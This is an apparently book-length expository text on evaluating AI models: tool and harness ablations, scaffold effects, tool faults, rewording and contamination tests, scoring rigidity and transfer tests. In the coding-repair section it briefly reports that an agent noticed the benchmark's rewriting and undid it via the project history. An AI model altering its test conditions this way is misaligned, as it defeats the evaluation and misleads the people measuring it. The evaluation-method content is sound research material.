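Tools add less to the stronger models' scores, partly because those models miss fewer questions without them. But the gain is also smaller as a share of the missed questions: 18% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Fable 5.1. These scores don't show which tool helped. An online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, based on Anthropic's documentation, lists what Mythos Preview had in the condition with tools: web search, page fetching, code execution, and software that condensed the context every 50,000 tokens so that the model could work through up to 3 million. Its 7.9-point gain could come from facts it found, calculations it ran, or being able to work through more tokens.

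### Two aids that do the same job

Suppose a system has a calculator and can also run code. The evaluator gives it the 400 rate problems with both tools, with only the calculator, with only code execution, and with neither. The scores below are invented.

| | Code execution on | Code execution off |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator on | 80% | 80% |
| Calculator off | 79% | 52% |

Removing both the calculator and code execution lowers the score by 28 points, but removing the calculator alone lowers it by one point, and removing code execution alone doesn't lower it at all. An evaluator who tested only the separate removals would wrongly conclude that the system hardly needs either tool. The interaction is the joint loss minus the two separate losses, 28 − 1 − 0, or 27 points. It would be zero if each tool contributed independently, and it is large here because either tool can do the arithmetic.

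The interaction can also be negative. If every problem required the system to look up a pump's flow rate and then multiply, removing search might lower the score by 30 points, removing the calculator might also lower it by 30, and removing both might still lower it by only 30. The interaction would be 30 − 60, or −30, because each aid is useless without the other.

Some evaluators want to divide the 28 points between the aids. One method averages each aid's loss over the two orders of removal. Removing the calculator lowers the score by 1 point if it goes first and by 28 if it goes second, an average of 14.5, which leaves 13.5 for code execution. This division is only a convention. If a firm's calculator service fails while code execution still works, the expected loss is 1 point rather than 14.5.

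Six aids can be combined in 64 ways, so testing every combination on 400 problems takes 25,600 answers at one per problem. A smaller plan uses 14 conditions: all the aids, none of them, each one removed alone, and each one supplied alone. If removing an aid doesn't lower the score but supplying it alone raises the score a lot, the aid has a substitute, which the evaluator can find by testing pairs. The plan misses an aid that has a substitute but only helps when a third aid is present, such as the calculator in a task that needs search first.

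*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) measures a nearly perfect case of substitution. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was given a fact early in a task and later needed it to choose among ten options. The software kept either the whole history or only recent turns, and some versions let the model look the fact up again. Each condition covers 200 tasks.

| | Lookup available | No lookup |
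|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 100% | 100% |
| Recent turns only | 100% | 7.5% |

Removing either aid alone did not change accuracy, but the model guessed when both were removed. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern, except that it declined to choose when it had neither aid. Even with lookup available, cutting the history made gpt-6-luna's runs four times as expensive, because the provider could reuse less of its prompt cache.

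### The same model in different agent software

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model was to try each question three times under each of three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it plays a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews the work. In the third, it writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

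On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study, but the two scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor, while the others had web search and a text editor. The scores also exclude runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

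Comparing the two elaborate scaffolds isolates the effect of the planning software better, because they had identical tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with the rater, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse when it planned first, scoring 23% on the easier questions, so the same software can be the best choice for one model and the worst for another.

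Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the crashed runs excluded, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

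METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to half. It compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimized for their own models. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled comparisons. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. All four were complete, working scaffolds, so the result shows that good agent software can be interchangeable, but not how the models would perform without any.

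### Puzzle games with and without special software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The organisers, ARC Prize, call the software around the model a harness.

Before launching the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the organisers hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its games, then tried the harnesses on other games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The organisers concluded that success with a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. Their example is more mixed, since neither game was among the original three and the harness worked on one of them. They decided to publish official scores without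 special harnesses or tools, and the best model at launch scored 0.5%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the benchmark's official software handicapped OpenAI's models. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest turns when the history grew too long. OpenAI changed these two settings, neither of which is specific to puzzles, to keep the reasoning and summarize old turns. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

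ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, it scores 98.0% and 98.6%. The measured effect of reasoning effort in these games therefore depends greatly on the harness.

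Lencevicius tried to find out which part of the Provider Adapter helps, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

| Old turns | Invited to take notes | Past reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36 |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 72 |

Inviting the model to take notes adds 27 points to the third row's average, and keeping its reasoning adds 36. A model with both would score about 99 if the two effects were independent, but closer to 72 if they substitute for each other. Lencevicius didn't run that combination, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The averages are also uncertain because each row counts only one run per game. On one game, two runs of the first configuration scored 58 and 18, and counting a different run of that game in the third row would raise the row's average from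 36 to 50.

Extra software doesn't always help. One winner of an ARC-AGI-3 competition built a generator of candidate moves and an arbiter to choose between them, but the entry's best run had both switched off, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*.

### Rankings

If every model gained the same amount from a better scaffold, changing the scaffold would change scores but not rankings. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to predict how agents would do on a full benchmark from a subset of its tasks. For agents whose scaffold wasn't used to choose the subset, the best method ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but its predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. This is useful for saving money on evaluations. Ndzomga didn't swap any scaffolds, so the study doesn't show that models keep their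 rank when their scaffold changes, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do.

In Starace's results, the models' ranking can change with the scaffold. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.7 by about 69% to 56% with ReAct, but Opus won by 84% to 75% with the planner, actor and rater scaffold. If crashed runs count as failures, however, Opus scores about 70% with the second scaffold and Gemini stays ahead.

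Published comparisons often change the software for only one of the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. The 38.3% came from running different software on the public games, which are easier than the games used for official scores.

### Tools that work badly

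Removing a calculator doesn't show how a system will respond when the calculator times out or returns an incomplete result. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested these cases with seven models and 16 simulated tools, for tasks such as converting units and querying a database.

| What the researchers changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Names and descriptions of the tools | 91.8% |
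| Running conditions, such as timeouts and partial results | 68.8% |
| The content the tools returned | 45.5% |

The models did worst when parts of a tool's output were missing, succeeding only 14.2% of the time. The test's design explains part of that failure, because success required the original result and a model that correctly reported a gap would have failed. A human reviewer judged the answer at least partly recoverable in all of the lightly damaged outputs, but in only 70% of the moderately damaged ones and 35% of the heavily damaged ones.

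The models sometimes handled outright failures better than outdated or incomplete results. An evaluator who wants to know how a depot's assistant will cope with an unreliable calculator should therefore include outdated and incomplete answers in the test, as well as error messages.

Zheng and colleagues also combined faults at different stages and concluded that they often make each other worse. At medium severity, the models completed 44.8% of tasks with two faults, compared with 62.1% with the more damaging fault alone. But two faults would do more harm than one even if they were unrelated. Multiplying the average success rates for the separate faults gives the rate expected in that case. This is roughly 55% at medium severity, so there does seem to be some extra damage. At heavy severity the expected rate is 21%, about the same as the measured 20%.

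### Changed formats and unfamiliar conditions

A scaffold can also change the question unintentionally. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models with and without three kinds of agent software on tests of properties such as bias and truthfulness, collecting 62,808 observations. Two kinds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, sends each to a separate model call and combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

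Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold was dropping the answer options. A shorter account by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reports that the options survived in at most 4% of the 1,285 separate calls traced. Passing the options along recovered 40% to 89% of the loss, depending on the analysis. When Gringras compared conditions with the same answer format, the scaffold's effect was typically under two points.

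Question format alone can change scores substantially. Without any scaffold, five models gave safe answers to 83.0% of the questions on a bias benchmark when the questions included answer options, and 99.2% when they didn't. On a test of general knowledge, removing the options lowered the score from 85.4% to 76.2%. To avoid mistaking the effect of format for that of the scaffold, an evaluator can log the exact text sent to the model in every call and test both formats with and without the scaffold. The scoring code also needs checking. METR found that its code had rejected some correct answers from Claude Code and Codex because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

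Averages across models can hide real scaffold effects too. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes nearly cancel in the average over all six models.

Training is another confound. A model that has always had a calculator may do badly without one because its habits and instructions are based on having one, even if it could do the arithmetic another way. Zheng and colleagues saw something like this when they obscured the names of tools. GPT-5.4 mini completed 21 of 30 tasks with the obscure names, and all 30 when plain names were added alongside them. OpenAI made a similar argument about discarding a model's earlier reasoning in ARC-AGI-3, since it trains its models to work with that reasoning in view. That case is less clear, because discarding the reasoning both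 puts the model in an unfamiliar situation and removes information it needs.

The evaluator can allow for unfamiliarity by letting the system adapt. Suppose the system scores 52% without a calculator or code execution, 28 points below the full system. The evaluator tells it that the tools are missing and uses 50 separate practice problems to develop instructions that make it multiply step by step and check the result. If it then scores 70% on the original 400 problems, 18 of the 28 lost points came from a poor prompt. The full system should get equally careful instructions, or the comparison will favour the reduced one. Fine-tuning is riskier because thousands of worked examples could teach the model arithmetic it couldn't do before.

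In Lencevicius's lookup experiment, gpt-6-luna scored 7.5% without the history or a lookup. Adding a one-sentence instruction to repeat anything to be carried forward raised its score to 28.5%.

### Whether the tools should count

Some evaluators discount tools because they think a score achieved with them overstates the model's ability. Reynolds would credit a system only with what it can do with minimal aids, and the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 worried about measuring the human intelligence that went into a harness. For example, a programmer who writes a maze-solving strategy into the harness has solved part of the puzzle for the model.

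People who would count the tools reply that accountants keep their spreadsheets when their work is judged, and that deployed systems keep their tools too. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

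Clark and Chalmers didn't count every aid as part of the mind. In their example, Otto relies on his notebook constantly, can consult it easily, trusts what it says, and wrote the entries himself because he accepted them. A memory file that a system writes and consults in every session comes close to Otto's notebook, but a harness full of strategies written by a person doesn't, because the model had no part in producing them.

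Software that the model writes for itself falls in between. In a harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver and added modules for combat and moving guards as it met them. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models built and revised whole harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, and the results ranged from zero to near the maximum. Building a good harness evidently takes skill that only some of these attempts showed, so it makes sense to credit the model for it.

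Critics of Clark and Chalmers, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that depending on something doesn't make it part of your mind. Evaluators don't need to settle this dispute. Even a neurologist who agrees that Otto's notebook is part of his mind would test him without it to find out how far his disease has progressed.

As with the calculator, the scores with and without tools support different claims. A buyer normally needs the score with the usual tools. The score without them shows what the model itself contributes. This matters to someone who wants to know whether a better score came from a new model or from new software, or who plans to use the model where the tools aren't available.

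Comparisons with people need more care, because some aids only give a model abilities that people already have. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a model that writes and runs its own programs has an advantage over them. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Provider Adapter gives a model a similar memory, so in that respect it allows a fairer comparison with human players than the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the thoughts it writes down.

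## Rephrasing the question

Rewording is the mildest form of distribution shift, because the task and the right answer stay the same. If a system solves the pump problem as published but fails a reworded version, its success depended on the presentation. The system may have relied on particular words or a familiar layout, or it may have memorized the problem during training.

### From a synonym to a new sum

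| Change | The pump problem afterwards | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and syntax | "In 13 minutes a pump shifts 1,846 litres. How many will it shift in 31 at the same rate?" | How clearly the question reads |
| Layout | The same words, with each fact on its own line | Nothing, if every word survives |
| Order of options | 4,402 moves from option A to option C | The letter of the right answer |
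| Names | The pump belongs to Temitope instead of Mary | How common the name is in training text |
| Numbers | 7,104 litres in 37 minutes; how many in 89? | The arithmetic and the answer |

The last row, often counted as rewording, also tests arithmetic. New numbers usually come from a template, such as "A pump moves *a* litres in *b* minutes. How many does it move in *c*?", with a rule that *b* must divide *a*. The template can produce 1,200 litres in 12 minutes and a question about 30 minutes, which most people can solve in their heads (100 litres a minute, so 3,000). It can also produce the version in the table, where the system has to find the rate of 192 litres a minute and multiply it by 89 to get 17,088. Both versions use the same words and steps, so a system that solves the easy one and fails the hard one may understand the problem but multiply badly.

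### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built the best-known template test, *GSM-Symbolic*, from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions of it, making 50 new tests of 100 problems each, and ran 25 models on them. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of their scores on the new tests. The researchers suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training rather than reasoning logically.

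Scores also varied between the 50 tests. For one model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst differed by more than 12 points, a spread the researchers found striking. A system that makes occasional errors can vary this much by chance. If each of 100 answers had an independent 85% chance of being right, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 16 points apart.

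Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The numbers in the new versions also tended to be larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in their range. When the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

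The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a short program and let a computer do the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

This weakens the original evidence, although the other 12 models may still have been affected, since a test with 100 templates can easily miss a small fall. The 21 models that did better on the originals all answered the same 100 questions, so their results aren't independent. If those questions had slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would have done better on them.

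The correction for number size is rough too. It adds up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, which gives 5.9 for the pump problem, 7.4 for the version with 7,104 litres and 5.6 for the version with 1,200. By this measure, the 1,200-litre version is nearly as hard as the original, even though it can be solved with mental arithmetic. To change the numbers without changing the difficulty, an evaluator can let the system use a calculator in both conditions or have people attempt both versions.

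### Making and checking the variants

1. Write several rewordings of each problem, making one kind of change at a time.
2. Check by program that every number and unit has survived.
3. Have people who haven't seen the original answer the new version, and reject it if they disagree or can't tell what it asks.
4. Run the original several times, then run the rewordings.
5. Report the mean accuracy, the share of problems right in every wording, and the share of answers that flip.

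Language models now write most rewordings, and many are faulty. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make small changes to test questions, from spelling to dialect. For classification tasks, four people checked whether each modified question was fluent and contained the intended change, and they kept 70% to 90% of the items for most types of change. They then answered the questions without knowing the original answers, and could mark a question as ambiguous. This is a good way to find accidental changes of meaning, because the checkers don't know which answer to expect.

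*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) automated the checks. It alters the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, including paraphrasing them and changing their format. A program confirms that the numbers are intact. For a paraphrase, one language model then checks that the new text implies the old, and another checks that the content and answer are the same. Across all seven kinds of change, 4,473 of 5,673 candidates passed. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but a model that checks paraphrases may overlook the same ambiguities as the model that wrote them, and Golsefid didn't compare the checks with human judgments.

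The study also grades each paraphrase from 1 to 5 by how many characters differ from the original. A paraphrase intended to be level 3 counts as level 2 if that is how much it actually changed. Otherwise, a model could look robust to heavy rewording when it had only been tested on lighter rewording. Character counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since moving a sentence to the end changes many characters but may not make the question harder.

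With a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to try many rewordings once each than a few rewordings many times. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Jagged Frontier*. If an evaluator runs each rewording *K* times and makes *R* runs per problem in total, the variance of the average is (*K*σ² + ν)/*R*, where σ² is the variance in the chance of success between wordings and ν is the random variance within one wording. If σ² is 0.04, ν is 0.12 and *R* is 20, twenty rewordings run once each give a variance of 0.008, or a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. Five rewordings run four times each give 0.014, or 11.8 points. Evaluators still need repeats to find out whether a particular wording causes trouble.

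### Three measures

Suppose a system answers five problems, each in its original wording and three others.

| Problem | Original | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

The mean accuracy is 16/20, or 80%. It is also 80% in every column, so an evaluator who compared the original score with the score for any other wording would find no difference. But the system got only one of the five problems (20%) right in every wording, and 6 of the 15 reworded answers (40%) flipped, meaning that they were right where the original answer was wrong, or the reverse. A system that always solved the first four problems and never the fifth would also have a mean of 80%, but it would get 80% of the problems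 right in every wording and none of its answers would flip.

Chance alone can produce poor consistency. If a system had an 80% chance of getting any answer right, whatever the wording, it would get all four versions right only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, and its answers would change between right and wrong from one version to another 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The evaluator should therefore ask the original question four times and calculate the same measures. If these are also about 41% and 32%, the wording made no difference. The number of versions also affects measured consistency, because the same system would get all eight versions right only 17% of the time if there were eight.

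Flips have two common definitions. Otmakhova and colleagues count changes between right and wrong in either direction, because a system that succeeds only after a rewording also depends on the wording. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) count changes in the answer itself. If a system answers 4,388 to the original question and 4,420 to the rewording, and both answers are wrong, only the second definition counts a flip.

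### Results for text questions

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. This figure is still widely cited, though it is the largest swing on a single task and not typical. Golsefid's study found much smaller effects. The scores below are accuracies weighted toward the more heavily altered versions.

| Model | Unaltered | Paraphrased | New format |
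|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 73.2% |

Paraphrasing lowered each model's score by 1.5 to 3.8 points, while format changes clearly lowered only GPT-4o mini's. Neither change pushed any model below 80% of its own baseline at any level of severity. Some other changes, such as contradictory instructions, lowered scores much more.

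None of these four models is current. *TEMPER* (2026) includes some newer ones in a test of emotional rewording, and finds that GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each lost 1% to 3%. None of the losses was significant with 200 to 400 problems, but a small real effect is plausible because all four models got worse. On the same mathematics problems, 13 of 14 open models got significantly worse.

### Agents

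When a system works in many steps, a small change at the start can affect every later step. Zhang and Guo gave agents about 11,150 altered questions in mathematics and general knowledge. They report that paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, new formatting and irrelevant sentences did.

That average depends heavily on a few models. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points, so the 20 sets of runs with Qwen models must have averaged about 40. Yet a larger Qwen model, held back for a final check, showed a gap of only about one point. The gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold. A small Qwen model had also written the paraphrases, and another had checked them. When a different model reviewed 1,486 of the checker's decisions, the two agreed only moderately, so some paraphrases may have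 changed the question and made a new answer appropriate.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) also finds, in tests of ten models, that altered inputs consistently lower agents' performance. The size of the drop depended more on which part of the interaction changed than on the type of change, so paraphrases may not always be the most damaging.

Programs are particularly well suited to rewording tests because a computer can check that the meaning has survived. Mahmud and colleagues rewrote the code around real software faults without changing what it does, then asked coding agents to repair the faults. They used 14 kinds of rewriting, such as renaming variables, swapping the two branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. To check that the rewriting didn't change the code's behaviour, they applied each kind separately to three large projects and ran all 42,971 of the projects' tests, which all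 had the same outcome as before.

They then tested four models in two scaffolds on 54 repair tasks, running each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The repair rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, significantly in six of them. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler scaffold on the harder benchmark. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of that drop, so the repair rate must have fallen by nearly 40 points on each of them and hardly changed on the rest.

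No model was consistently the most robust. On the same tasks, Qwen 3.6 lost 0.2 points in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other. Even successful repairs often became more expensive, by up to 23%, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

Two of the 14 changes insert useless code containing keywords from the fault report, which is more like adding irrelevant sentences to a word problem than rewording it. In one case, this code misled Opus when it searched for the keyword. Some agents also noticed the rewriting, and one checked the project's history and undid the changes.

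### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The most recent results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

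The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and got at least one right answer in every family. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best. The lowest score among the smaller and faster models was below 20%.

A system that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, so the fall from about 97% to 86% doesn't mean that the variations confused the models. If the errors had been concentrated in a few families, the consistent score would have stayed closer to 97%. The leading models therefore seem able to do all of these tasks but slip occasionally on many of them. These slips still matter to someone who wants to automate a simple job without checking the results.

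The benchmark is weak evidence about the effect of wording in particular, because about 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception and some of the variations change what is in the picture. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, so the scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

### Contamination

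A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Rewording can expose this, because a model that has memorized a question word for word loses its advantage when the words change. But the score may also fall because a machine's paraphrase is less clear than the published wording. To allow for this, the evaluator can write new problems of the same kind, keep them private, reword them in the same way and compare the two drops in score. The scores below are invented.

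| | Published, original | Published, reworded | New, original | New, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model remembers the wording | 90% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Model remembers the solution | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |

In the first row, rewording lowers the score by 9 points on the published problems and by 2 on the new ones. Paraphrasing itself accounts for 2 points of the drop on the published problems, and the other 7 suggest contamination.

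In the second row, the model has memorized 4,402 as the answer to the problem about the pump and the 1,846 litres. It recognizes the problem in any wording, so rewording lowers its score by 2 points on both the published and the new problems and doesn't reveal the contamination. Its score is 8 points higher on the published problems than on the new ones, which is a sign of contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. Changing the numbers would detect a memorized answer, but not a memorized method for that template.

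Remembering a method is a fault only if the method works just for stories the model has seen, and rewording those stories can't show whether it does. Kelly and colleagues avoided much of this problem by writing new questions, and they have published only about a fifth of them.

### Whether the scoring is to blame

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that this sensitivity comes mostly from rigid scoring rather than from the models themselves. If a rewording leads a system to answer "4.402 cubic metres", a program that looks for "4,402" will mark it wrong even though it is correct. Another rigid method checks which of the listed options the model considers most probable, without reading its written answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between paraphrases. This was true even of older models such as Llama 2, so the smaller variation wasn't simply due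 to improvements in newer models. The judge's verdicts also agreed closely with those of people.

However, the judge may have the same weakness, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two sets of instructions with the same meaning. GPT-4o mini chose the same response under both sets on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions is a very small sample, and checking a number against an answer key should be easier than choosing between two responses.

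Rigid scoring also can't explain every result. Golsefid's scoring program accepted several answer formats and compared numerical values, yet paraphrasing still lowered scores by a few points. Mahmud and colleagues scored repairs by running the software's tests, which don't depend on how the agent phrases anything. When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B often returned no answer, which even a lenient judge couldn't have marked as right.

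The objection is therefore strongest when an evaluator matches text exactly or reads off option probabilities. It is easy to check in any particular test, because only the flipped answers need to be reread. If 14% of 400 answers flip, a person can read all 56 pairs in an afternoon and count how many "wrong" answers are correct but in an unexpected form.

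## Carrying a skill into another domain

The pump problem makes the method almost obvious, because it gives an amount and a time, asks about another time, and adds "at the same rate". Rewording leaves most of these cues in place. A transfer test removes them by putting the same calculation in a subject where nobody expects it, so the system has to recognise that a method it knows applies, as well as carry it out. A system might solve every rate problem it is given but fail to recognise one in an invoice.

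Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between situations that look alike, from far transfer, between situations that have little in common on the surface. They had argued for a century about whether far transfer happens at all. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed the lack of progress on researchers comparing different things under the same name. They described nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Three concern what carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance researchers look for, and how much people must remember unprompted. The other six are the subject, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality, such as text or pictures.

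| Version of the pump problem | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| A typist types 1,846 words in 13 minutes. How many in 31? | Subject, slightly |
| A graph shows the pump's steady output up to minute 13. What will the total be at minute 31? | Modality |
| A log shows 1,846 litres after 13 minutes of steady pumping. A contractor bills for 4,800 litres after 31. Should the depot pay? | Purpose, and nobody mentions a sum |
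| A novel's narrator makes a similar claim about a ship | Subject and purpose, and nobody mentions a sum |

The novel is farther from the original than the typist is, but the rows don't form a single scale. A model with poor vision may find the graph harder than the novel. Barnett and Ceci therefore thought it misguided to estimate one effect size for far transfer. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), a theoretical framework, builds on their taxonomy but proposes to measure how performance declines as "transfer distance" increases. This assumes a single distance. An evaluator who wants to measure such a decline should change one dimension at a time.

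### A literary question with an answer key

Reynolds gives the example of applying mathematical reasoning to literary analysis, but provides no test questions or marking rule. If an evaluator asks for a mathematical reading of a poem, one critic may admire a count of the stressed syllables that another finds pointless, and both could like a fluent essay that contains no sound mathematics.

The narrator says the ship travelled 4,800 miles, though its pace gives 4,402. An answer about his reliability is easier to mark here because arithmetic can check it. But asking whether he is reliable about the distance directs the system to the right sentence, and a system that always distrusts narrators would answer correctly.

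A better version uses a short, newly written story in which the narrator makes four claims, about the weather, a quarrel, a debt and the voyage. The system must say which claim, if any, the rest of the story contradicts. Each story comes in two versions, one with an error, in which the ship makes 4,800 miles, and one without, in which it makes 4,402. The system gets credit only if it is right about both, so it gains nothing by always choosing the voyage or always answering "none". Several readers should agree on the answer key beforehand. If the story doesn't say that the pace stayed the same, for example, a reasonable reader may suppose that the wind improved. Even then, the test covers only checking a text for consistency, which is a small part of literary analysis.

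### Three explanations for one failure

A system that misses the false claim may have failed to apply its arithmetic. It may also know too little about fiction, and treat whatever a narrator says as true. Or the story may simply be harder, because the figures are pages apart. Four conditions help to separate these explanations:

1. **The skill at home.** The system gets the plain rate problem with the same figures.
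2. **The target knowledge alone.** It gets the same kind of story, but the contradiction requires no arithmetic. For example, the narrator says he never met the captain, after describing their dinner.
3. **The combination.** It gets the story with the ship's progress.
4. **The combination with a hint.** It gets the same story and the advice that working out a speed may help.

The scores below are invented.

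| Situation | Skill at home | Knowledge alone | Combination | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill transfers | 92% | 95% | 85% | 87% |
| The system doesn't recognise the sum | 92% | 95% | 41% | 84% |
| It lacks knowledge of fiction | 92% | 48% | 41% | 43% |
| The combination is harder | 92% | 95% | 41% | 45% |

An evaluator who ran only the combination would see 41% in three of the four situations and couldn't tell them apart. If the stories required only the skill and the knowledge, and errors in the two were independent, the system would get about 0.92 × 0.95 = 87% of the stories right. The first system comes close to this without a hint and the second with one. The third system should get about 0.92 × 0.48 = 44%, so its lack of knowledge explains its low score.

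The fourth system has the skill and the knowledge, but the hint barely helps it. The evaluator can put the two sentences about the voyage side by side and ask again. If the score rises, the system had trouble finding the figures in the full story. Testing people on the full stories would show whether the task is hard for them too.

The hint comes from an experiment in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), which asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In Pedone and colleagues' (2001) summary of the results, about 10% found the solution without a story and about 30% after reading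 about the general. Roughly another 50% found it after a hint to use the story. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with a hint, part of their difficulty was retrieving the earlier material. Most of these people could use the idea but hadn't thought of it, so a model that needs a hint is failing in a way that people often do too.

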